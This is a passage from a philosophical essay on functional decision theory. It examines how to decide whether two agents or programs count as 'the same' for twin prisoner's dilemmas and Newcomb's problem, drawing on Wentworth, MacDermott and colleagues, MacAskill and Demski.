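Wentworth adds that the correlation is relative to the information we have about the structures. This is a problem for his own example, in which both copies know the whole setup. A copy that has read its source code has no uncertainty about $b_1$, so the mutual information is zero whether there was one designer or two. The bit of mutual information exists only for someone who hasn't read the code. Wentworth asks readers to treat the structure as a variable, which restores the bit, but then the boundary around the players depends on ignoring something the players know.

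A modeller could also keep the two copies separate by including their method in the high-level description. If the model of each phone records that the phone maximises its objective by subtraction, the model no longer omits the correlated detail, and two separate boundaries pass the test. This model is less abstract than the one Wentworth has in mind, which retains only input-output behaviour, but it shows that correlated structure alone does not require merging the copies.

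By this criterion, information also leaks between systems that nobody would call twins. Suppose one stranger writes A and another writes K, the program that always cooperates, and both use whichever of two compilers is popular that year. An observer who knows what each program does, but not which compiler was popular, learns one bit about one program by inspecting the other. The genome comparison has the same weakness, because two people share most of their genes without being one agent. Wentworth's requirement that the merged system maximise something may exclude such pairs, but then that requirement, rather than the leak, separates twins from strangers.

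### Why the correlation should matter

Wentworth himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that the payoffs depend on what the phones choose, not on how they choose it, so an agent who wants money has no evident reason to care whether the other phone also subtracts. He tentatively answers that we should not treat the agent as knowing her own input-output function, because an agent who could predict her own choice might do the opposite and falsify the prediction. If she doesn't know which function she runs, she can still infer from the known similarity in structure that the other copy's choice will match hers, whatever hers turns out to be.

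This answer relies on logical uncertainty, uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. Wentworth had hoped to postpone that topic, and he calls his failure to say why this kind of validity matters "kind of embarrassing". He suspects one could redefine an intervention as replacing information about the agent's function with other information, but he has not worked this out.

A further problem with the answer is that the agent's payoff depends on the correlation between the choices, and shared structure is only one way of finding out about it. Suppose she thinks her program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If she knows that the other phone runs a copy, learning her own choice would give her one bit of information about the other phone's choice. She would get the same bit if independent designers had built the phones and she knew only that their programs compute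 the same function. Once the agent's function counts as unknown, the pair whose methods share zero bits matters to her as much as the pair whose methods share one bit, so there is no longer a reason to draw the boundary by shared structure.

Wentworth's second objection is that convergent evolution might lead two programs to compute the same function under similar pressures, without any correlation between their structures. Here he defers to Abram Demski, another decision theory researcher. By Wentworth's account, Demski holds that the theory should deal with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily with agents who just happen to have the same code. This view handles the two coins that both select subtraction. It is less decisive about convergent evolution, because selection for the same function is itself a reason. Two designers working independently may both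 write programs that compare $r$ with $p$ because the game rewards the comparison. Their programs then behave alike for a reason, but their methods carry no information about each other, and the test for leaks would still count them as two agents.

Some arguments for cooperation depend on pairs like these. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe or multiverse. He argues that if we take the values of some of their inhabitants into account, we make it more likely that they do the same for us. Nobody installed a common program in both civilisations, so a rule that treats two systems as one agent only when they share structure would probably exclude these partners. A rule that requires correlated behaviour could include them.

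Wentworth also notes that an agent might want to randomise to make her low-level details independent of her copy's, so that the abstraction she wants becomes valid. In our example, each phone could toss its own coin at startup to choose between subtraction and digit comparison. If the modeller is unsure only about the method, the mutual information drops from one bit to zero, and the phones count as two agents instead of one. The coin doesn't affect what either phone would choose. Yet an FDT agent who drew her graph by this criterion would lose the shared node when she tossed the coin, and would start to defect. This result is strange, and I think it counts against using the criterion as FDT's missing account of sameness.

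Wentworth relates a detailed description of the world to a coarser one, both written in the third person, from an observer's standpoint. A commenter on his post was more interested in first-person descriptions, written from the standpoint of whoever is choosing. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard model of rational choice, "you" face options with uncertain consequences, and to apply the model to somebody else we have to guess what that person expects from each option. The commenter also regarded interventions as first-personal, because we produce them by acting, and thought it hard and perhaps impossible to fit choice into a purely third-person physics. Wentworth replied that the first-person element was largely what he had been trying to remove. He wanted a third-person interpretation of probability and a way to ground utility maximisation in selection processes.

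This disagreement matters for the two phones. If the only valid agent model puts both phones inside one boundary, an observer has a good description of the pair. But that boundary doesn't determine whether the program on one phone has the option of cooperating while the other phone defects. Using the observer's model to advise one copy requires the further premise that the copy's options are those of the pair.

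### What a merged node assumes

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* openly relies on the premise that both players will make the same choice. Its players are self-interested, very nearly perfectly rational, and aware of all this about each other. The essay argues that such players know that "I cooperate and the other player defects" is not a possible outcome, so they choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A causal graph represents this premise as a single node for both players' outputs.

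Causal graphs do not handle copies of an agent well. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of the agent, and that the agent then has no well-defined input and output channels. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, Garrabrant says his main issue with causal graphs is that they don't work well with abstraction. One of his examples is a case where one agent simulates another and the modeller wants to put several copies of the same structure into the graph.

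Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two players' choices and $w$ the first player's payoff. The merged model has only two variables, a joint choice $z$ and the payoff $w$. If both players cooperate, $z$ is "cooperate", and if both defect, $z$ is "defect". If one cooperates and the other defects, $z$ has no suitable value, because the merged node can represent only matching choices. An abstraction map must send every detailed state to some abstract state, so the modeller might read $z$ from the first player's choice alone. The table shows the result when both players would cooperate if left alone.

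| What we force | First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Merged model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | cooperates | cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both choices to "defect" | defects | defects | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only the first choice to "defect" | defects | cooperates | $1,001,000 | **$1,000** |
| Only the second choice to "defect" | cooperates | defects | $0 | **$1,000,000** |

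In the last row, forcing the second choice leaves $z$ free, so it counts as doing nothing in the merged model, which still predicts mutual cooperation. Adding a third value for $z$, "split", would not fix this. When the choices split, the first player gets either nothing or $1,001,000, depending on who defected, so "split" hides a difference that affects the payoff, just as total cholesterol did. Four values would make the model right in every row, but they would amount to two separate choices again.

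The merged model is a causal abstraction of the two players only if every allowed intervention sets both choices together. When both phones run one program, the engineer can do this by editing the source file before installing it. If the phones receive the same inputs, no edit to the file can make them behave differently. The restriction to matching changes then reflects how the phones were programmed.

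But once each phone has its copy, editing the source file changes neither phone, and tampering with one phone changes only that phone. By the time the program deliberates, it is too late for the edit that would justify the merged node. A defender of CDT can therefore accept every claim about the source file and still say that the copy on the first phone has no influence over the second.

Two independent inventors have no common file. An experimenter could visit both workshops and make both phones defect, but that would take two interventions, and she could stop after the first. She could also change the payoffs, which both programs read, but then the phones would be playing a different game. If the modeller's list allows only matching changes to the inventors' phones, nothing in the inventors' world explains that restriction. An FDT agent supposes a change in the function itself, which has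 no physical counterpart here.

### Setting a choice and setting the rule behind it

Perhaps the trouble comes from intervening on choices, when the agent should be thinking about the rule that produces them. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule. CDT sets the choice itself, given what the agent has observed. If $\tilde D$ is her rule and $U$ her utility, FDT instead maximises

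$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D=\tilde d)].$$

This formula omits the observations, a feature that MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected her to leave the $1,000. The prediction depends on her rule, so setting the rule changes the contents of the box. A CDT agent who chose a rule instead of an individual action, ignoring her observations, would therefore take one box, but she would still defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

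| Theory | What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | her choice | takes both boxes | defects |
| Updateless CDT | her rule, as a physical variable | takes one box | defects |
| FDT | her rule, as a logical variable | takes one box | cooperates |

The twin case differs because "intervening on the rule" can mean two things there. MacDermott and colleagues require a causal model to include a way to intervene on each variable and a way to measure it. One way to intervene on the agent's rule is to alter the compiled program on her machine, which leaves the twin's machine alone. The source code is then a common cause of two separate rules. Another way is to alter how the source code compiles in every case. This also changes the twin's rule, so the graph gains an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call this second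 kind of model logical-causal. Even with the added layer of mechanisms, the modeller still has to choose between one agent and two, and she does so when she defines an intervention on a rule.

Unlike a merged node, their logical graph keeps a separate variable for the twin's rule, so a modeller can force that rule to defect without changing the agent's own. But the arrow between the rules would point the other way if the twin drew the graph. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues say one could imagine the two rules causing each other, and explain that they model the world from one agent's first-person perspective. The commenter told Wentworth something similar. A merged node treats the twins symmetrically and avoids the causal loop, but it can't represent twins who differ.

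A CDT agent could in principle learn what she needs to know from experiments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest finding sufficiently similar agents who face the same problem, randomly assigning their acts, and recording the results. With pairs of phones, an experimenter could run two such trials. In the first, she tosses a separate coin for each phone to decide whether it cooperates or defects. Phones that cooperate then average $500,000 and phones that defect average $501,000, because the other phone cooperates half the time in either case. In the second, she tosses one coin per pair and installs the same program on both phones, so cooperating phones get $1,000,000 and defecting phones get $1,000.

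Both trials are sound. One measures the effect of changing a phone and the other the effect of changing a source file, but neither shows whether a program that deliberates is more like the phone or the file. The experimenter could run the paired trial on the independent inventors only by giving both the same program, which would create the common source their case lacks. MacDermott and colleagues call the general difficulty FDT's epistemic problem, meaning that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would discover the result of a logical intervention.

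MacDermott and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem with an updateless version of EDT, which would condition on the agent's rule instead of intervening on it as FDT does. This version would need only observed correlations and would still cooperate with a twin. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent who used it would not need merged nodes, but she would give up the distinction between dependence and mere correlation that FDT was supposed to draw.

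### An identical person who defects

One puzzle shows how easily an argument can switch from one graph to another. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by a critic who thinks FDT too underspecified to give any advice, describes somebody who is psychologically identical to the agent at all times before a prisoner's dilemma and then defects. It seems the agent should defect too, since cooperating would earn her nothing. But then the two are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, however, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect.

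The essay anticipates the reply that if the agent bases her choice on the other person's, the two can't be running exactly the same algorithm, because only she is responding to the other. It therefore stipulates that her choice is not based on the other person's, and asks what she has most objective reason to do rather than what is best given what she knows.

Each step of the argument holds in some graph, but no single graph supports all of them. Concluding that she should defect because the other person does requires separate nodes, since we hold the other person's choice fixed and vary hers. Concluding that she should cooperate because they run the same algorithm requires a merged node, since we vary both choices together. The return to "different algorithms" pairs her cooperation with the other person's defection, a state that does not exist in the merged model. If we keep to one graph,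 we get one answer: she should defect if the nodes are separate and cooperate if they are merged. In the merged graph, the other person's defection means that her own function defects too, which is unfortunate for both of them and a mistake under FDT, but not a paradox.

The essay's description of the case doesn't determine which graph is right, because it specifies that the two people are psychologically identical *before* the game but not why the other person defected. Suppose both people have the same decision rule, but a tremor occasionally makes someone's hand press "defect" regardless of the rule. If a tremor caused the other person's defection, a different rule would not have prevented it, and the agent has most objective reason to defect. If there was no tremor, the shared rule produced the defection, and changing that rule before the game would have changed both choices. FDT can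 then recommend cooperation, if we accept the merged node.

The puzzle is a problem for one definition of sameness, under which two people run the same function only if their outputs agree on every input, including this game. Whether the other person is the agent's twin then depends on the choice she is about to make, so she can't first establish that they are twins and then use that fact to decide. To avoid this circularity, a definition must rely on facts settled before she chooses, such as the code the two run or how they came to run it. But comparing code would exclude the phone and mainframe programs that share no machine instructions, and requiring a common origin would exclude an identical person who had developed independently on another planet.

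## Two calculators that differ only in the minus sign

A test of sameness could ignore code and origin and compare only what two processes have done so far, but it would need a rule for when two outputs are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares used calculators to make subjunctive dependence look obvious. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill uses a different pair of calculators to argue that FDT gives no definite advice.

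His first calculator is ordinary. The second comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that its answers have a minus sign exactly when we would expect none. If we key 6288 + 1048 into both, the first shows 7336 and the second shows −7336.

If the minus sign means the same abroad as here, the foreign machine adds the numbers and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people there instead put the sign in front of positive answers, both machines add and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about which reading is correct. On his view, there are two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

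Describing the two calculators in more detail would not settle whether their computations count as identical. The machines could match transistor for transistor up to the part of the display that draws the minus sign, and a description that included this difference would still not determine whether the difference matters.

MacAskill then considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent, which should be FDT's easiest case. The simulation ends in some physical state, and someone has to interpret that state as "one box" or "two boxes". FDT recommends taking one box if the interpretation implies that the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if it implies that she ran a different one. MacAskill considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary, so he concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate. He expects the same problem for any account that requires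 the two algorithms only to be similar. If he is right, *Cheating Death in Damascus* cannot say that an agent controls what her twin's algorithm does "because those are the same algorithm", since there would be no fact about whether they are.

### Addition as a shared part

Some defenders of FDT reply that a machine's properties cannot depend on how people read its display, since two people may read it differently at the same moment. They take the displays literally and conclude that the machines compute different functions, because one displays 4 for 2 + 2 and the other displays −4. But the foreign machine has to compute the sum before it can add the minus sign, so both machines depend on addition, as would a machine that always displayed the sum plus one.

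This reply sensibly drops the demand that the whole function match, but it needs to explain what makes one function part of another. If $f$ is the ordinary calculator's function and $g$ is the foreign one's, then $g(x)=-f(x)$. But $f(x)=-g(x)$ too, so we could just as well say that the ordinary machine finds the foreign answer and reverses its sign. The equations don't make either function part of the other.

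The problem is worse if $f$ gives a different answer for every input we consider. Suppose the only inputs are 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. A music box that plays a different tune for each of them could be described as adding the numbers and then picking a tune by the total. Any other machine that responds to those three inputs would also have addition as a part.

To exclude the music box, a defender has to look inside it. If it stores a total, and overwriting that total changes the tune, then the box uses addition to produce the tune. If nothing reads the total, it is like the unread log of program K, which always cooperates. This test has a definite answer once we fix a level of abstraction and a list of interventions, but it may not be the answer the defender wants. The foreign calculator might turn 2 + 2 into (−2) + (−2) as the user presses the keys, then add those numbers and display −4 without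 ever storing a 4.

### Renaming the outputs

A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", just as they would be if they used different number systems. Suppose an English-speaking agent's simulation answers in French. She can compare taking one box when the simulation outputs "une boîte" with taking two when it outputs "deux boîtes". The first is better for her, whether or not "une boîte" and "one box" count as the same output. The commenter would also ignore differences in weight, power consumption and speed, because the payoffs in Newcomb's problem do not depend on them.

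The idea has a precise form. Let $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ pair each input of $f$ with exactly one input of $g$, and let $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ do the same for outputs. Then $g$ is a relabelling of $f$ if

$$g=\varphi_{\text{out}}\circ f\circ\varphi_{\text{in}}^{-1}.$$

We can find $g$'s output by translating its input into $f$'s terms, applying $f$, and translating the answer into $g$'s terms. For the calculators, $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ leaves every sum unchanged and $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign. Given 2 + 2, $f$ returns 4, which translates to −4, the answer the foreign machine shows. The equation holds whatever the sign means to the people who use the machine.

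If a relabelling is enough for dependence, notation has no effect on FDT's advice. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when she does $a$ and the other process outputs $b$, and let $\varphi$ pair her acts with its outputs. An agent who relies on that pairing chooses

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;u\big(a,\varphi(a)\big).$$

Renaming the other process's outputs changes the column headings of the payoff table and changes $\varphi$ to match, but the payoff for each of the agent's acts stays the same. For example, if we call the simulation's final state "two boxes" instead of "one box", we must also specify that this predictor fills the opaque box when the simulation outputs "two boxes". The agent still gets $1,000,000 by taking one box. To change the advice, we would have to change which of the simulation's outputs goes with which of her acts, and that is more than a change of notation.

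The pairing matters because a relabelling can also connect an agent to a process that does the opposite of what she does. Suppose program A cooperates when mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, and a mirror program defects exactly when A cooperates. Swapping the names of the two acts turns one program into the other, so they are the same up to relabelling. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, A would get nothing by cooperating, because the mirror program would defect, but A would get $1,001,000 by defecting. A player who knew only that some relabelling existed would not know whether to cooperate.

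### How many relabellings fit

Even the calculators have a second relabelling, at least for addition. If users can key in negative numbers in the usual way, we can pair $a+b$ on the ordinary machine with $(-a)+(-b)$ on the foreign one and leave the outputs unchanged. The ordinary machine shows 4 for 2 + 2, and the foreign one shows 4 for (−2) + (−2) because it omits the minus sign from the negative result. The equation again holds for every sum.

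People who press the same keys have set the same problem under the first relabelling, but not under the second, where 2 + 2 abroad corresponds to (−2) + (−2) at home. This could matter to an FDT agent, whose variable is indexed by her situation. If two players look at the same game, but the relabelling matches one player's game with a different game for the other, their choices are outputs of one function on different inputs. Supposing that the function gives a different output on one input does not by itself change its output on the other.

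Suppose next that we know which situations correspond, so that $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ is fixed. Two agents have the same $n$ possible acts, and in the one situation we have observed, both chose the same act. Any output relabelling that fits must pair that act with itself. It can pair the other $n-1$ acts in any order, which leaves

$$(n-1)!$$

relabellings. With three acts there are two, with four there are six, and with ten there are 362,880. They all fit what the agents did, and they disagree about the acts that neither agent took.

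MacAskill's argument is weaker in his own example, Newcomb's problem, because it has only two acts. Before we observe anything, there are two possible ways to relabel the outputs, the natural one and one that swaps the acts. A single earlier round in which the agent took one box and her simulation's output led the predictor to fill the box rules out the swap. In the story, we already know that the predictor is usually right, so adopting the swapped pairing for this agent contradicts the story.

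Observing more situations helps identify the output relabelling if the input map $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ is fixed. Once the agents have matched on $k$ of the $n$ acts, $(n-k)!$ output relabellings remain, so matching on $n-1$ acts is enough to settle the pairing. Further observations rule out less if the input map is free. Suppose two agents each have three acts and use each act once across three situations. Only one output relabelling fits if the input map is fixed, but all six fit if it is free, because reordering the situations can offset any reordering of the acts.

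Frequencies can still help, as they do with a substitution cipher, where the most common symbol probably stands for a common letter. Suppose each agent chooses one act in two of the three situations, a second act in the other, and never chooses the third. Then only one relabelling of the outputs can make the two agents match, even if the inputs can be mapped freely.

If two agents have equally many acts and we have observed each agent only once, some relabelling always makes their choices match, even if one of them chose by tossing a coin. MacAskill worries that on most accounts of computation, some part of the US economy might happen to run FDT's algorithm and would then have to change along with the agent's choice. Free relabellings make such accidental matches easier to find.

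### Three acts and two recommendations

A small game shows how much the remaining freedom can matter. Two programs each press one of three buttons, marked with a circle, a square and a triangle. Yesterday they played a game in which both pressed the circle. Today they face a new game with these payoffs for the first program:

| First program presses | Other presses circle | Other presses square | Other presses triangle |
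|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Square | $0 | $30 | $0 |
| Triangle | $0 | $30 | $0 |

Both players know which situations correspond, so they are only uncertain about which acts correspond. Yesterday's round is consistent with $(3-1)! = 2$ pairings of acts. The straight pairing matches each button with the same button. The crossed pairing matches circle with circle, square with triangle, and triangle with square.

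| First program presses | Payoff on the straight pairing | Payoff on the crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | $20 | $20 |
| Square | **$30** | $0 |
| Triangle | $0 | **$30** |

An FDT agent who relies on the straight pairing presses the square, and one who relies on the crossed pairing presses the triangle. A CDT agent has no preference between those two buttons, because they pay the same whatever the other program does. FDT's preference comes entirely from the pairing. The FDT agent can't choose between the pairings by comparing payoffs, since it can expect $30 under either.

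She could divide her confidence between the two pairings. If she gives the straight pairing a weight of $q$, the square is worth $30q$ dollars, the triangle $30(1-q)$ and the circle $20$. She presses the square if $q$ is above two thirds, the triangle if it is below one third, and the circle in between. If she considers the pairings equally likely, she therefore presses the circle, which she would not do if she were certain of either pairing.

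Everyone reads the symbols in this game correctly and agrees which button is the square and what it pays. They disagree about a dependence claim, namely what the other program would have pressed if the first program's function had returned something else.

Replaying yesterday's game would not show which pairing is right, because deterministic programs would press the circle again. Playing a different game could help, since the crossed pairing would no longer fit if both programs pressed the square there. But applying that result to today's game assumes that the same pairing holds in both. That assumption is safe for calculators, because their sign convention does not change from sum to sum. It is less safe for two strangers, who might respond alike when little is at stake and differently when a lot is.

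### Inferring one output from the other

Another reply is to drop the requirement of sameness and count two programs as linked if working out what one does helps someone work out what the other does, even if they compute different functions. The two calculators are linked in this sense, because anyone who learns that the first shows 7336 can infer that the second shows −7336. The inference can also work in only one direction. Someone who knows a sum can infer what a machine that shows whether the sum is odd or even will display, but can't recover the sum from the display.

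One defender of the test imagines an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma from a red room against a twin in a blue room. Her code is written in C, and her twin's is in a language identical to C except that upper and lower case have swapped meanings. She supposes that her program cooperates and considers a complete record of its steps. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record gives another valid record, so the same program would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so the twin cooperates too. By the same reasoning, if she defects, the twin defects. She therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

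This argument establishes the pairing for both acts, including the one she will not take. It would also establish the pairing in the three-button game if the second program were a translation of the first. Translating a record that ended with the square would produce another record that ended with the square, which would rule out the crossed pairing. Behaviour alone could not do so. The test also applies to programs that are not translations of each other. Program B compares binary digits and shares almost no steps with program A, which subtracts. But a proof that both programs cooperate exactly when one payoff exceeds the other lets a reasoner infer one program's choice from the other's.

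However, whether two calculators count as linked under the inference test depends on how good the observer is at arithmetic, much as the result of Wentworth's test for leaks depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows that 2 + 2 is 4 gains nothing from looking at the first calculator, since she can predict the second without it. The test's defender grants that it works only for programs hard enough to run that a shortcut is noticeable.

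The defender answers that FDT needs the test only to find copies of the agent's own reasoning, and that the agent does not yet know her own output while she deliberates. This is a good answer until she learns her output. If she proves that her program cooperates, the supposition that it defects contradicts what she has proved, and as MacAskill points out elsewhere in his essay, every proposition follows from a contradiction. She could then infer both that the twin cooperates if she defects and that the twin defects if she defects. To use the test, she needs a rule that blocks such inferences.

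### Is the pairing like a Bayesian's prior?

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, accepts that the indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT, since nobody knows what the counterfactuals it needs look like. But he compares it to the choice of a Bayesian's prior, the probabilities she starts from, which many people already tolerate as deeply indeterminate. He suggests we could treat logical counterfactuals as subjective in the same way, instead of looking for an objective fact that fixes them, though he adds that "greater indeterminacy is still worse".

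On this view, the weight $q$ in the three-button game is part of the agent's outlook. FDT gives her definite advice once she has a $q$, as expected utility theory does once she has a prior. This answers the objection that FDT gives no advice at all, but the comparison is not fully reassuring, because evidence usually limits the damage a strange prior can do. Two Bayesians who disagree about a coin's bias will nearly agree after a thousand tosses, provided neither ruled out the truth at the start. A thousand replays of yesterday's game would not bring two FDT agents who disagree about the crossed pairing any closer to agreement, because both pairings predict the same thing every time.

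Demski thinks he has other reasons to need facts about which computations are running. He holds that whether an organism is suffering should depend on the computation, not the material that runs it, so anyone who accepts MacAskill's general claim that there are no such facts has to give up that view of the mind. This argument doesn't supply the pairing that FDT lacks, however. A theory of suffering could count two brains as running the same computation however we name their states, and still not specify which act of one corresponds to which untaken act of the other. Demski agrees with MacAskill that a successful account must not imply that very many physical processes run very many algorithms at once.

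MacAskill's argument is therefore weakest where he applies it most boldly, to a predictor who simulates the agent. Renaming the simulation's outputs changes nothing, and a record of correct predictions or a translation between the two programs determines which output corresponds to which of the agent's acts. His argument is stronger for agents who have matched on a few occasions and whose code nobody has compared. Several relabellings fit such agents, their behaviour may never show which one is correct for the acts they do not take, and FDT's advice can depend on which one is. MacAskill allows that very major work might produce a version of FDT that overcomes the problem. He sees little reason to attempt it, because he thinks any version would still tell some agents to take an option they know to be worse.

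## A predictor who models only the agent's reasons

FDT most easily handles predictors who simulate the agent, but few predictors do. Someone who forecasts a friend's choice usually knows a lot about the friend's motives and nothing about the neurons behind them. Other forecasters rely on a rule of thumb. Under FDT, the agent should take some of these forecasts into account and ignore others, so she needs to know which depend on her decision function. We can use Newcomb's problem to calculate how much dependence is enough.

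### Newcomb's problem and its threshold

In this problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or also take the transparent box, which holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if she expected the agent to two-box.

Let $p_1$ be the chance that the opaque box is full if the agent's function outputs "one box", and $p_2$ the chance that it is full if the function outputs "both boxes". One-boxing is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p_1$ dollars and two-boxing $1{,}000{,}000\,p_2+1{,}000$, so one-boxing is better when

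$$\Delta=p_1-p_2>0.001.$$

For a CDT agent this difference is always zero, so she takes both boxes. An FDT agent has to work out $\Delta$ for the predictor she faces.

| Predictor | Chance of a full box if the function outputs "one box" | Chance if it outputs "both boxes" | $\Delta$ | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | same either way | same either way | 0 | −$1,000 |
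| Models the agent's reasons, right 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | $399,000 |
| Simulates the agent, right 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | $979,000 |

The last row matches the calculation by Yudkowsky and Soares, whose FDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000.

The figures of 0.40 and 0.98 assume that all of the predictor's accuracy comes from tracking the agent's function. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this. If 70% of Scots one-box and 70% of the English two-box, a predictor who only checks passports is also right 70% of the time, but her $\Delta$ is zero. Suppose an agent knows that the predictor is right 70% of the time but not how, and gives probability $\lambda$ to the predictor modelling the agent's reasons and $1-\lambda$ to her checking passports. Then $\Delta=0.4\lambda$, and the agent should one-box if $\lambda$ is above one in 400. Unlike a weight on two descriptions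 of the same machines, $\lambda$ is a probability about an ordinary fact, what the predictor did before filling the box.

### Predictors who never run the algorithm

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors would neither run nor represent the agent's algorithm. A predictor might instead know that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, or know how the agent has chosen before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, the agent's favourite colour, and expect the agent to find it hard to leave behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the match between such forecasts and the agent's choice as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT two-boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. He adds that this appeal never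 seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

Several commenters on the essay accept that FDT two-boxes against the nationality predictor but deny that this counts against it. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else, an English agent finds it empty whatever she does, so she may as well take the $1,000. A Scot who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. One commenter observes that EDT might also recommend two-boxing, since no English one-boxer gets the million. That is right if the agent knows her nationality and knows that the predictor uses nothing else. The example therefore gives little support to the intuition for one-boxing, which comes from seeing people get rich because they are the kind of people who leave the $1,000.

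The other two examples are harder to classify. The agent's past choices were also outputs of her function, but on different inputs, because she had different memories then. Whether a different output today would mean a different record depends on whether the two occasions count as one decision problem, as with the gym-goer's weekly choice. The green paint influences the agent through a craving. If the predictor expects everyone who loves green to take the green box, however they reason, the forecast would have been the same even if this agent had reasoned to a different conclusion. A different conclusion might have changed the forecast if the predictor expects this agent to weigh the craving against the money and give in.

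Abram Demski would distinguish Newcomb problems in which the prediction depends on the agent's function from those in which it is only evidence about her choice. He would expect FDT to one-box only in the first kind. He still sympathizes with MacAskill's complaint, because he thinks FDT two-boxes more often than one would like, and he treats handling such cases correctly as a requirement for a future account of logical counterfactuals.

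Demski also suggests that a prediction based on nationality might depend on the agent's decision after all. Suppose 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children, and it is part of why one Scottish agent two-boxes. If her reasoning had led her to one-box instead, the other readers might have one-boxed too. Demski grants that a 10% change may not alter the forecast. For example, if the predictor goes by what most Scots do and 30% of them one-box, switching the readers raises the figure to 40% and the box stays empty. If 45% one-box, the switch raises the figure to 55% and the predictor fills the box. The agent should one-box if she gives the second kind of case a probability above one in a thousand.

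The 10% figure depends on the level of abstraction. It is based on the assumption that everyone who reasons from the fairy tale shares the relevant part of the agent's function, whatever else they believe. Under a coarser description, everyone who learned a similar moral from any story would switch with her, while under a fine enough description she would be the only Scot to switch.

### Where the advice changes

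MacAskill next objects to how FDT treats cases between a correlation and a predictor. If a physical process, such as a lesion, makes people likely to one-box and also leads to money in their opaque boxes, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If somebody instead inspects the lesion and fills the box when it shows that the agent will one-box, MacAskill presumes that FDT recommends taking one box. He finds it arbitrary that involving another agent should matter so much. We could vary how well the inspector understands what she is doing, from fully to not at all, or make the lesion more complicated step by step until it works like a predictor. Somewhere in each series, a tiny change would reverse FDT's advice.

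A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes the presumption and argues that the lesion comes before the agent's decision in the graph whether or not anyone looks at it, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in either case. This seems right if the inspector only checks whether a lesion is present. But suppose the "lesion" is the whole structure of the agent's brain, and the inspector can tell what it leads to only by working through the agent's reasoning. Then her forecast does depend on the agent's function. The forecast depends on that function only if it goes through the agent's reasoning, and adding a person to the chain doesn't ensure that it does.

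The same commenter and Demski both reply that any theory that maximises something has sharp switches in its advice. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, a traveller will at some point abruptly prefer the other hotel. Demski adds that CDT's advice can also flip when the probability of one causal structure rises slightly. To apply this to predictors, consider a series of devices in which device $k$ reasons correctly through the agent's considerations with probability $k/1{,}000$, and otherwise checks her passport. Then $\Delta=k/1{,}000$, and the advantage of one-boxing is $1{,}000k-1{,}000$ dollars. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for device 0, the options tie for device 1, and one-boxing is better by $1,000 for device 2. The advice reverses, but little money is at stake near the switch because each step changes the advantage by only $1,000.

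This reply works when $\Delta$ changes gradually, but not if dependence is all or nothing. Suppose a device counts as running the agent's function once it passes some threshold of resemblance. Then one extra wire could raise $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.98 and turn a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $979,000. No hotel price does that, and I think this is the version of the objection that should worry a defender of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want dependence to come in degrees, since they write that an imperfect model leaves it "weakened, but not eliminated". But their formula takes the graph and its probabilities as given, so it doesn't provide the degrees.

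One defender of a modified FDT, which looks for relabellings the agent can profit from, says the advice changes more than once along the spectrum. He recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, and usually against a shrewd person with a good gut feeling for who will one-box. He recommends taking one box against a true simulator, unless the agent can reliably tell whether she is inside the simulation. In that case, he recommends one-boxing inside it and two-boxing outside, which yields $1,001,000.

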